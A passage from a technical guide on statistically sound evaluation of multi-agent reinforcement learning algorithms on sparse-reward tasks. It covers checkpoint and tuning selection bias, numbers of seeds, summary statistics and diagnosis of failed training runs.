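| Final policy | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Average over training | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Best average checkpoint | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| Each run's best policy | 11.1 | 14.3 |
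| Each run's best policy, tested again on new episodes | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The two teams are equally good, but the erratic one appears almost 30% better when the experimenter picks each run's best policy. Averaging the runs before picking reduces this inflation because it removes some of the noise.

The inflation is proportionally greatest when returns are close to zero. A team that acts at random and averages 0.05 deliveries per episode will make about five in a 100-episode test. The best of 41 such tests will contain about ten, so the reported score will be about twice the true one. Anyone who compares a best checkpoint with a random team's plain average could mistake the difference for learning.

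The published score for CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little data, was its highest from ten tests during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that CURL's baseline scored far higher than CURL when evaluated the same way.

### Testing the chosen policy again

The remedy is to choose the policy on one set of episodes and score it on another. In the example, both teams' scores return to 10 in the second test. Gorsane and colleagues recommend testing the best policy on ten times as many episodes as the regular tests use, so 320 instead of 32. This adds little computation because only one checkpoint gets the longer test.

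A second test removes the luck in the measurement, but it leaves real differences between checkpoints. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) compared each run's best checkpoint with the mean of its last five on a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots. The best checkpoint was between 5.5 and 13.6 percentage points higher on average, depending on the algorithm. On one task, closing a dishwasher, runs of the algorithm DEAS peaked at an average success rate of 97.0% and ended at 27.2%. Each test used 100 episodes, so luck cannot explain a difference that large.

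If a developer can save and test checkpoints, they can use the best policy found during training, so its score on new episodes is the relevant one. If training has to continue unattended, the final score matters more. An evaluator should report both scores, since a large gap between them shows that the algorithm tends to lose what it has learned.

The effect of the checkpoint selection rule varies between studies. In *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship navigation benchmark, choosing checkpoints on the test data instead of a separate month of data raised one of the main scores by only 0.13 percentage points on average. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on training language models, recomputed its results under three checkpoint rules. The large leads remained, but several leads of less than a point reversed. An evaluator can run the same check on existing data, and should not rely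 on a ranking that holds under only one rule.

### Tuning also selects for luck

Choosing the best settings from a search creates the same bias as choosing the best checkpoint. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 equally good settings with three runs each, and single runs have a standard deviation of 5 deliveries. The best three-run average will be about 5 deliveries above the true mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends at least a two-stage procedure, with one set of runs to choose the settings and a new set to estimate how well they perform.

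Sparse rewards make the first stage less reliable. If a setting leads to learning in half its runs, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three tuning runs will fail and the search will discard it. Short trials make this worse because they favour settings whose runs happen to find a reward early.

The usual ways of choosing a training length can also mislead. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) trained with increasing budgets on a few test datasets and picked the smallest budget at which rewards levelled off. It used recorded data, so it did not have to find rewards by exploring. In RWARE, rewards also stay level, at zero, before a run has learned anything, so the same method could pick too small a budget.

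*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that, on simulated robots and video games, automated tuning tools matched or beat a grid search with less than a twelfth of the budget. Many of these tools estimate how the score depends on the settings and try the most promising ones. If all the early trials score zero, the tools can't tell which settings are promising. An experimenter can start with a wide random search and switch to an automated tool once some trials have succeeded.

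### Equal trials or equal computing time

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as a minimum, trying the same number of settings for every algorithm. Gorsane and colleagues ask for the same computing budget. These two standards conflict when one algorithm takes much longer to run.

In the 2025 benchmark, 40 million steps took MAPPO about 12 hours and QMIX about 46. At that rate, a search over 20 settings with three seeds each would take about 720 hours for MAPPO and 2,760 for QMIX. In 720 hours, QMIX could complete only 15 runs, enough to test five settings. Giving both algorithms the same number of trials makes sense in a study of what each can achieve, but giving them the same amount of time is more useful to a developer with a fixed budget.

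Under the tenfold step rule, QMIX would train for 4 million steps when MAPPO trains for 40 million. By the same timings, QMIX could have completed about 10 million steps in the 12 hours MAPPO needed, so the rule would have given it less than half as much time. MAPPO may also have used more processors, because it ran ten copies of the simulator in parallel and QMIX ran one. A fair comparison of computing use therefore needs the number of processors as well as the time.

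### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. **Set the number of steps.** Use the random-policy check to choose a budget in which a random team would score many times, for example 100. Give every algorithm the same number of steps and record the time as well, so that readers can also compare the algorithms at equal time.

2. **Write down the search before starting it.** Use the same number of settings and seeds for each algorithm, and run the trials at full length. Include the settings that control exploration. For QMIX, the range for lowering ε could run from 1% to 50% of training.

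3. **Check whether the ranges were too narrow.** The experimenters behind *JumpStart* compared how often their best trials and all their trials had a setting close to the edge of its range. The typical difference was only 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the ranges were wide enough. This check needs some successful trials. If all of an algorithm's trials score near zero, widen its ranges and give every other algorithm the same number of extra trials.

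4. **Train again with new seeds.** Use the chosen settings and leave the tuning runs out of the final scores.

5. **Fix the scoring rule in advance.** Test every algorithm at the same number of checkpoints, choose a policy on one set of episodes and score it on another. Report the final policy's score too.

6. **Report the whole cost.** For each algorithm, give the steps and hours per run, the hardware, the number of parallel simulators, the ranges searched, the number of settings and seeds tried, and the settings chosen. Count failed trials too.

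The entry for QMIX might describe runs of 40 million steps, each taking 46 hours with one simulator. Tuning would cover 20 settings with three seeds each, for a total of 2,760 hours, and the settings would lower ε over periods ranging from 400,000 to 20 million steps. The final runs would use new seeds, and the best of each run's 41 checkpoints would be scored on 1,000 new episodes.

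## Choosing how many runs to do and how to summarise them

After tuning, an evaluator trains each algorithm again with new seeds and compares the scores of those runs. On sparse-reward tasks the scores often fall into two groups, because some runs learn to earn the reward and others stay near zero until the training budget runs out. The mean can then be far from every run's score, and the usual five runs give only a rough estimate of how often the algorithm succeeds.

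### Runs that succeed and runs that stay at zero

Suppose a fraction f of the runs reach the same return S and the rest score zero. The mean is fS and the standard deviation is S√(f(1 − f)), so the standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − f)/f), which depends only on f. This ratio is 1.41 if a third of the runs succeed, 1 if half do and 0.71 if two-thirds do.

These ratios turn up repeatedly in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which prints a mean and a spread for each algorithm but not the individual runs. If the spread is a standard deviation, simple sets of runs reproduce many of the entries:

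| Algorithm and task | Printed result | Runs that would give it |
|---|---|---|
| MAT-DEC, tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 6.00 ± 8.49 | 18, 0, 0 |
| HAPPO, tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 1.46 ± 2.06 | 4.4, 0, 0 |
| MAT-DEC, tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 27.85 ± 19.71 | 43, 41, 0 |
| QPLEX, Overcooked, small kitchen | 86.67 ± 122.57 | 260, 0, 0 |
| QPLEX, LBF, 3 agents on a 9×9 grid | 0.60 ± 0.49 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
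| EMC, same LBF task | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 1, 0 |

The values in the right-hand column are inferred, not published. The paper describes its spreads as 75% confidence intervals over five seeds, but four of these reconstructions use only three runs. Other sets of runs are possible. For example, five runs of about 21.7, 8.3, 0, 0 and 0 also have a mean of 6.00 and a standard deviation of 8.49.

However, the paper's description can't be right for every entry. For five non-negative returns averaging 6.00, the standard formula gives a 75% interval of at most ±8.1, which occurs when one run scores 30 and the other four score zero. In LBF, where the return cannot exceed 1, a mean of 0.60 allows at most ±0.33. QPLEX's reported spread of 0.49 is exactly the standard deviation of three successes and two failures, the largest possible with that mean. If the spread is a standard deviation, the QPLEX runs must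 therefore all have scored close to 0 or 1. The EMC entry does not fit a standard deviation over five runs, which could be at most 0.45 for its mean. Perhaps some entries come from fewer runs, or the tables mix formulas.

The split between successful and failed runs matters when ranking the algorithms. MAT-DEC has the highest mean in the tiny four-robot warehouse, ahead of HAPPO's 24.07 ± 0.71. If the reconstruction is right, MAT-DEC's successful teams deliver more than 40 shelves per episode, but one run in three delivers nothing. HAPPO's runs all end near 24, so a developer who can do only one run might well prefer it.

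### What five runs can detect

A simple model assumes that each run takes off within the budget with probability q, independently of the others. It leaves out when a run takes off, which depends partly on the wait for the first reward.

Suppose algorithm A has q = 0.6, algorithm B has q = 0.4, and an evaluator trains each five times. A has more successes in 63% of such comparisons, and the two tie in 20%. In the other 17%, B has more successes, so an evaluator who picks the algorithm with more successes will choose the worse one.

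Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if successes fell at random between the two algorithms. With five runs each, the only splits in successful runs that are significant at the 5% level are 5–0, 5–1 and 4–0. A 5–2 split has a p-value of 0.17. In the example, fewer than 5% of comparisons produce one of the three significant splits in A's favour, so the test almost always fails to detect a real difference. With ten runs each, the figure rises only to about 5%.

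The number of runs per algorithm needed to detect a difference 80% of the time, testing at the 5% level, is approximately

n = [1.96√(2q̄(1 − q̄)) + 0.84√(q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂))]² / (q₁ − q₂)²

where q₁ and q₂ are the two probabilities and q̄ is their average. For 0.6 and 0.4 this gives 97. Fisher's test is more cautious than the approximation and needs about ten more. At the 2025 benchmark's speeds of 12 hours per MAPPO run and 46 per QMIX run, 97 runs of each would take more than 5,600 hours.

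Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. If one algorithm works in 90% of runs and the other in 20%, Fisher's test detects the difference 54% of the time with five runs each and 84% of the time with ten. Ten runs are therefore enough to distinguish an algorithm that usually works from one that usually fails, but not to rank two algorithms that both work about half the time.

Evaluators more often use a formula for the difference between two means:

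n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula to a success rate that varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per configuration, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. If successful warehouse runs score 20 and the others score zero, comparing success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 means σ = 9.8 and Δ = 4, and the formula gives 95 runs, almost the same as before.

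The evaluator must first estimate σ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, which works well when scores vary smoothly but can fail badly on a sparse task. If each of two algorithms has a 10% chance of succeeding in any run, there is a 12% chance that all 20 pilot runs fail. The estimated σ is then zero, and by the formula no further runs are needed. In that case the evaluator should conclude only that successes are rare within this budget.

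Comparing many algorithms makes the requirement stricter. Eleven algorithms form 55 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level could produce two or three false differences even if all the algorithms were equally good. Holm's correction, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses in a study of language-model training, guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.0009 for 55 tests. With five runs per algorithm, the smallest p-value Fisher's test can give is 0.008, when every run of one algorithm succeeds and every run of the other fails, so no result could pass.

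### Why more test episodes cannot replace training runs

A trained team's score comes from a set of test episodes, and an evaluator can run thousands of those in the time that one more training run would take. However, the extra episodes only measure the same trained team more precisely. With n training runs and m test episodes for each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²_run / n + σ²_episode / (nm)

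The first term is the variation between training runs, and it does not shrink as m grows. Suppose half the runs reach 20 deliveries and half reach zero, so σ_run is 10. Suppose also that a single team's score has a standard deviation of 4 between episodes. Five runs tested on 100 episodes each give a standard error of 4.48. Testing them on 10,000 episodes each reduces it to 4.47. Ten runs tested on ten episodes each give 3.19.

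*Probe with Participation Trophies* states that "training seeds are the units of replication." It averages the checkpoints within each seed and then compares those averages, rather than treating a run's checkpoints as separate runs. It also does not count the 200 evaluation questions its models answered as 200 seeds. For a condition with no successes in eight runs, it calculates that the true success rate could still be as high as 37%.

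Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, tested for significance across episodes instead. They compared a new variant of MAPPO with six other multi-agent algorithms on nine tasks. They trained one team per algorithm and task, always with seed 42, and tested each team on the same 100 unseen episodes. To determine which differences were significant, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences in episode results by size. Their method had the highest mean on eight of the nine tasks.

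The test gives good evidence that one trained team is better than another on new episodes, but it cannot show that the algorithm would produce a better team with a different seed. If an algorithm learns the task in only half its runs, then half the time, one of two runs of it will succeed and the other will fail, and the difference would nearly always be significant in a test over 100 episodes. Saleh Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is conditional on the shared seed. They chose to use their available compute for many test worlds instead of many training seeds.

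One of their baselines, MAVEN, scored 40.48 on one firefighting task and −60.00 on a version where fires spread and start at different rates. A team scores −60 if it never puts out a fire. With only one run on each task, readers cannot tell whether MAVEN is unable to learn the second version or had an unlucky seed.

### Evidence on how many runs are enough

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave an early warning about small samples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves. A t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, although both groups used the same algorithm and settings. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this example shows that such a difference can occur,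 but not how often.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a method for choosing the number of seeds. They relate that number to the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist and the chance of missing one that does, for both the t-test and a test based on bootstrap intervals. They also warn that these error rates become inaccurate when scores break the tests' assumptions. The t-test assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which they don't when some runs score 0 and the rest score 30.

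In the most thorough study of small numbers of runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of play per game. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the 100 to find out how much a published result would have changed with different seeds. Researchers usually summarised results on this benchmark by the median score across the games. Estimating that median reliably took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough.

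In a second test, Agarwal and colleagues compared two sets of runs of one algorithm after raising the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% rise with the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% rise took about 100. With no rise, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. Detection took fewer runs with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the scores.

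In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulator for robots that must earn reward while limiting unsafe behaviour. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and measured how the 95% confidence interval on each task narrowed as they added seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Beyond five, extra seeds brought only small gains on most tasks, though the team used ten for their main results.

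The averages combine tasks with very different intervals. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On the hardest, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to runs that occasionally fail to learn. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. This can easily happen on a warehouse task too. If half of all runs succeed, there is a 25% chance that three runs will all succeed or all fail.

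Five seeds should therefore not become a general rule. When half the runs score zero and the rest reach the same return, the standard deviation equals the mean. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about 124% of the mean in each direction with five runs, 72% with ten and 47% with 20. Going from five runs to 20 would make a large difference here, although it made little difference on most of the CRAX tasks.

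### When pairing seeds helps

An evaluator can sometimes get more from the same number of runs by training both algorithms on the same list of seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) sets out when this works. If the two algorithms' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation ρ across seeds, the variance of the mean difference over n pairs is

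(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

A positive correlation makes the estimate more precise, because a seed that raises one algorithm's score tends to raise the other's, and the shared effect cancels in the difference. With equal standard deviations, r paired runs give the same precision as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones. Pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero, and it is less precise than using separate seeds when the correlation is negative.

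Sharma tested pairing runs by seed in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes, with and without the option of paying a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured. In one comparison, basic income reduced an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, which excludes zero, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the same runs were treated as independent, which does not.

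The two versions used the same learning algorithm and differed in a single policy option. Sharma suggests that a given seed tends to lead both to the same kind of tax system. Seeds could have a similar effect in the warehouse on two versions of QMIX that differ in one setting. If each version takes off in half its runs and the two have the same outcome on eight seeds out of ten, the correlation is 0.6, and ten pairs of runs with shared seeds compare the versions about as precisely as 25 independent runs of each.

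QMIX and MAPPO would probably gain much less. Their networks differ and they use random numbers differently, so a seed that gives one a helpful start is not much more likely to help the other. The seed can still give both the same initial warehouse layout, but the episodes diverge as soon as the robots act differently. On GPUs, even two runs of the same program with the same seed can diverge.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same list of 50 seeds for all its algorithms. The simpler, table-based algorithms all derived the environment's random events from each seed in the same way. Those with neural networks first used the seed to create a separate stream of random numbers for their initial weights. An evaluator who wants to pair runs by seed needs to check these details, because the same seed number does not guarantee the same random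 events.

Pairing also has drawbacks when there are few seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tests paired differences by reversing their signs in every possible combination and counting how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. Five pairs have 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test can't reach the 5% level however large the difference is. A paired t-interval with five pairs is also about 20% wider than an unpaired one if the paired results are uncorrelated, because it has fewer data points for estimating the variance. Pairing makes most sense for comparing two versions of one algorithm with at least ten seeds.

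### What common summaries do to split results

Suppose an evaluator trains an algorithm ten times on one warehouse task, and each run scores 30 if it succeeds and zero if it fails. To find the interquartile mean (IQM), the evaluator drops the two highest and two lowest scores, since a quarter of ten is 2.5, which rounds down to two, and averages the remaining six.

| Successful runs out of ten | Mean | Median | IQM |
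|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) is zero with two successes, the same as for an algorithm that never learns, and 30 with eight, the same as for an algorithm that always learns. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM because a few extreme scores can dominate a mean. On a sparse task, though, the extreme scores may come from the only runs in which the team learned anything, so dropping them removes the result the evaluator most wants to know about.

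The IQM was designed for scores pooled across many tasks, where each task contributes a small share of the total. Pooling does not solve the problem if there are only a few tasks. Suppose an algorithm succeeds in all ten runs in each of two warehouses and in three out of ten in a third, with normalised scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Seven of the 30 scores are zero. Dropping a quarter of the scores from each end removes all seven, so the IQM is 1.

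The median jumps from 0 to 30 between four successes and six, and it is also biased in small samples. If the true chance of take-off is 0.4, the true median is zero, but 32% of the time five runs will include at least three successes and have a median of 30. The median of five runs is therefore about 9.5 on average. With 100 runs the bias nearly disappears, so an algorithm tested on five runs has an advantage over an equally good one tested on 100. Agarwal and colleagues measured a similar bias on Atari. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's lead over an earlier method.

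The mean at least changes with every success, but the symmetric interval usually reported with it can include impossible negative values. For two successes in ten runs, the 95% t-interval is −3 to 15 deliveries. A bootstrap interval avoids the negative values. The evaluator draws ten results at random, with replacement, from the original ten, records their mean and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these means, which in this example is 0 to 15 deliveries.

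If every run failed, every bootstrap sample also consists of failures, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. An algorithm with a 20% chance of take-off fails in all five of five runs about a third of the time, and the interval would then wrongly suggest certainty. For experiments with few runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task and then computes one summary across all the tasks. This gives an interval for the whole suite but not for individual tasks. When they checked the method on Atari, the intervals were still too narrow with only three runs.

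The fraction of runs that succeeded can have its own interval, which should not shrink to a point when every run fails. *Temporal-Causal Inference* uses the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions. For 50 runs, it is 92.9% to 100% if all succeed and 0% to 7.1% if none do. For ten runs, it is 6% to 51% if two succeed and 0% to 28% if none do, so ten runs establish little about the success rate.

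Counting successes requires a score threshold. A performance profile avoids choosing a single threshold by plotting, for every score τ, the fraction of runs that scored above τ. If two of ten runs score 30 and the rest score near zero, the curve drops to 0.2 just above zero, stays level until 30 and then falls to zero. The height of the level part is the fraction of runs that succeeded, and its right-hand end is the score they reached. If the curve slopes steadily downward, the runs do not form two groups, and the mean may be an adequate summary.

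The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm scores higher than a random run of another, with ties counting as half. If two algorithms take off with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and then reach the same score, the first has a 0.6 probability of improvement over the second. An evaluator should treat all runs below the take-off threshold as tied with each other. Otherwise, a failed run that scored 0.02 by luck counts as a full win over one that scored 0.00.

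No single summary can serve every purpose. The algorithms in the next table have the same mean over ten runs:

| Summary | A: three runs score 40, seven score 0 | B: eight runs score 15, two score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 12 |
| Median | 0 | 15 |
| IQM | 6.7 | 15 |
| Fraction that took off | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mean return of those runs | 40 | 15 |
| Probability of beating the other | 0.37 | 0.63 |

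B scores better on most of the summaries, and a developer who can train only once should choose it. But if the developer can train ten teams and keep the best, A is the better choice. If A's true chance of take-off is 0.3, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs will take off, and that team will deliver far more shelves than any team trained with B.

### The ten-run protocol

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol for cooperative multi-agent experiments that adopts most of Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations. By default, the experimenter trains each algorithm ten times on each task. Every 10,000 steps, the experimenter tests the current policy on 32 episodes and records the mean return with a 95% confidence interval. At the end, the experimenter runs the longer test described earlier on the best policy.

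To combine tasks, the experimenter rescales the final returns on each one so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled returns go into a table with one row per training run and one column per task. The experimenter then computes the IQM and the optimality gap from this table, both with stratified bootstrap intervals. The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a chosen target. Under the protocol, the experimenter also reports performance profiles, the probability of improvement and the raw data.

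This is a large improvement on reporting the mean of five runs, and the profiles and raw data would reveal a split between successful and failed runs. Three details need care when rewards are sparse.

The protocol's wording seems to call for computing the interval around each learning curve over test episodes, which would leave out the variation between training runs. With ten runs available, the experimenter should compute it over the runs instead.

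Rescaling can also turn noise into an apparent result. If no algorithm learns a task and the returns range from 0.00 to 0.03, the algorithm that happened to do best gets a score of 1, and the task counts as much as one where some teams delivered 40 shelves. Fixed reference points avoid this. The Atari study sets 0 at a random player's score and 1 at an average human's. A warehouse benchmark could set 0 at a random team's score and 1 at a strong published result on the same version of the task.

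The protocol's third problem is the IQM, for the reasons above. The protocol could keep it for summarising a large suite but should also report the fraction of runs that began to learn on each task, with a Wilson interval. Ten runs remain a sensible default because they can distinguish an algorithm that usually works from one that usually fails. If the fractions are closer, the evaluator can either do many more runs or report that the experiment did not settle the ranking. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until a difference becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

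### What to report for each task

The most useful figure plots each training run as a separate line. It shows whether the runs form two groups, whether the failed runs were still flat at the end, and whether any run learned the task and later stopped succeeding at it. Averaging ten runs produces a gradual rise even if every successful run improved suddenly.

The evaluator also needs to define take-off before looking at the results. In the smallest two-robot warehouse, where random play probably makes about 0.05 deliveries per episode, a run could count as a take-off once it averages at least one delivery per episode in three consecutive tests. If the runs that take off score far above those that don't, a threshold of two deliveries will give the same count, which the evaluator can check from the same data.

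Suppose six out of ten runs take off, after 4, 7, 9, 15, 22 and 31 million steps, in a budget of 40 million. The mean of those six times is about 15 million, but it leaves out the other four runs, which would have needed more than 40 million steps if they ever took off. The median over all ten runs is between 22 and 31 million. Leaving out the failures can make an unreliable algorithm look fast, because the average then includes only its luckiest runs. A curve showing the fraction of runs that have taken off by each step includes every run, and a reader with a smaller budget can use it to look up the chance of success within that budget.

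The evaluator should report the return of the successful runs separately. Suppose the six successful runs finish at 31, 30, 28, 26, 25 and 22 deliveries, for a mean of 27. A run that starts improving late has less time to improve, so a low final score may mean that the training budget was too short, not that the algorithm had reached its limit. The individual learning curves help to distinguish these cases. When only one or two runs succeed, the evaluator should list their scores instead of averaging them.

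The entry for this algorithm would then show that 6 of 10 runs took off (95% interval 31% to 83%), that the median time to take-off was between 22 and 31 million steps, and that the mean return after take-off was 27 (range 22 to 31). A conventional results table would show a mean return of 16.2 ± 13.4 for the same ten runs, with the failures counted as zero.

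## Finding out why a team scored low

A training run can end near zero because the team never found a reward, because it found thousands and learned nothing from them, or because it learned to deliver and then lost the skill. These failures need different remedies, and the final score is the same for all of them. An evaluator can usually tell them apart by putting four questions to the training record:

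| Question | Likely fault if the answer is no | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Did any training episode earn a reward? | Exploration, or a software error that loses rewards | Run a random team through the training code; start episodes near the goal |
| Did the value estimate respond? | Credit if only states near the goal respond; optimisation or a software error if none do | Track the estimate for a few fixed states; run tiny test tasks |
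| Did behaviour change afterwards? | Optimisation, or credit between agents | Compare the best training episodes with typical ones; train one agent alone |
| Did the gain persist? | Instability | Retest saved checkpoints and resume training from the best one |

The order of the questions matters because a value estimate can't reflect a reward the team never received. If the answer to one is "no", the evaluator should fix that fault before moving to the next.

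### Did any training episode earn a reward?

The evaluator should count rewards in the training episodes, not only in the test episodes. Test episodes are few and often run without random actions, so they can all score zero even when the team earned some rewards in training.

According to the random-policy check, random play in the smallest two-robot warehouse should produce about 50 deliveries in 1,000 episodes. If the log shows none, either the policy has learned behavior that produces no deliveries or the program is losing the rewards. To find out which, the evaluator can run a random team through the same training code with learning switched off. If deliveries then appear in the log, the problem is the policy.

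If random play would have scored rarely or never, poor exploration is the most likely cause. The evaluator can test this by placing a robot one cell from the goal, facing it and carrying a requested shelf, so that a random first action has a one-in-five chance of delivering the shelf. If the team learns from this start, the evaluator can move the start back in stages until the team no longer learns. If the team fails to learn even from beside the goal, the cause is further down the list.

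Where training episodes start can greatly affect learning. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), a simulated drone learned to fly through narrow gaps, with some episodes starting in informative states. Without those starts, it needed about three times as many samples to reach 70% success on a single gap, and it never got past the second gap when there were several in a row. It had to slow down before the second gap, but its reward for forward progress discouraged that. The experiment used one drone with frequent rewards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a warehouse team.

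The evaluator should choose the starting states by hand, because an algorithm that cannot reach the reward may also be unable to find useful places to start. *Curious Explorer* (2021) had the learning algorithm explore to find its own starting states. On tasks that were 20 steps deep, this greatly helped TRPO, but REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, earned no reward with or without the exploration.

### Did the value estimate respond?

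Once the log contains rewards, the evaluator can save a few states and record the learner's value estimate for each throughout training. Useful states are a robot carrying a requested shelf beside the goal, the same robot ten cells away, and a robot carrying nothing in a distant aisle. When a team delivers reliably, the estimates should decrease only gradually with distance from the goal.

If the value estimate rises beside the goal but stays flat ten cells away, credit isn't travelling back far enough, and longer returns may help. If it stays flat everywhere, the learner may be seeing too few rewarded steps, or the program may contain an error. To check for an error, the evaluator can train the value network repeatedly on one stored batch that includes a delivery. A working network should soon fit that batch closely.

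*Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, from the documentation of the AgileRL software library, describes a series of tiny "probe" tasks for locating errors. The step counts come from its MADDPG example.

| What the agents must learn | Learning steps | Failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| The only observation has a value of 1 | 1,000 | The value network's loss |
| The reward depends on the observation | 1,000 | The value network's learning |
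| A later reward is worth less | 3,000 | Discounting |
| The reward depends on the action | 1,000 | The policy's loss or updates |
| The best action depends on the observation | 4,000 | The algorithm as a whole, batching or settings |
| The reward depends on every agent's action | 8,000 | The multi-agent part of the algorithm, or settings |

All six tasks take 18,000 steps, compared with 40 million for a warehouse run, so it makes sense to run them before training starts. Passing them rules out gross errors, but they are too simple to show whether credit can propagate back through a 19-action delivery. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) presents a tool that monitors training for symptoms of faults and suggests fixes. The tool distinguishes faults in the reinforcement learning components from faults in the neural network.

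### Did behaviour change afterwards?

A learner's value estimates can be sensible while its behaviour stays the same. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes comparing the best episodes a run has generated with its policy's usual performance. A small gap points to a problem with exploration, because the run has produced nothing better to learn from, while a large gap points to a problem with optimisation. In environments with chance events, the comparison uses the average of the top 5% of episodes as the best performance.

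Berseth tested PPO and DQN, with four seeds, on video games and simulated robots. The best experience the agent generated was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards, the policy scored near zero although the run had generated many high-scoring episodes. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised returns but also widened the gap between the best experience and the policy, so even with better exploration, the agent still had difficulty learning from what it found.

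The gap is harder to interpret when rewards are very rare. Suppose at most one episode in 20 contains a delivery. All the deliveries then fall in the top 5% of episodes, so the average for that group is 20 times the overall average. This ratio is the same whether five episodes were rewarded or 5,000, but the team has had much chance to learn only in the second case. The number of rewarded episodes should be reported with the gap.

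How the evaluator runs the test can also hide a change in behaviour. In a simplified version of Breakout, Berseth found that DQN's random exploratory actions took it off high-scoring paths and that it did far better without them. But on a simulated running robot, PPO did poorly without the randomness. Testing a failed team with and without randomness takes little effort.

If behaviour hasn't changed, the evaluator can next train one robot alone. It should have as many requests as the team had, since the default would give it fewer and make rewards rarer. If the lone robot learns and the team does not, the cause is the shared reward, the changing behaviour of teammates or the traffic. Giving each robot in the team its own reward then tests whether the shared reward is the cause. In LBF with forced cooperation, the evaluator can instead pair the agent with a scripted partner that always goes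 to the food.

When the team fails at one point, the evaluator can restart from there. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that had an apple in view but turned and walked away. The researchers looked at the plans the agent had simulated before acting and found that it had rejected going to the apple because its learned reward model did not respond to the apple. They could also start their simulator from the state where an agent had gone wrong and explore from there by hand. If a warehouse robot stops short of the goal, the evaluator could restart from that state and compare the estimated value of each action.

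### Did the gain persist?

Echevarrieta and colleagues note that policies can repeatedly improve, deteriorate and recover during one run. A team may therefore score low because the final test came during a temporary decline. If an earlier checkpoint scored well and scores well again on new episodes, the evaluator can resume training from it several times with different seeds. If most of the resumed runs decline, the training is unstable, and a lower learning rate is an obvious thing to try.

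A second version of Berseth's comparison uses only the top 5% of recent episodes instead of all of them. If that figure has fallen too, the team has stopped producing successes and has little left to relearn from. The cause may also be that all the robots are learning at once. To test this, the evaluator can freeze all but one robot at the good checkpoint and continue training that one. If the gain now lasts, changes in each robot's behavior were probably disrupting what the others had learned.

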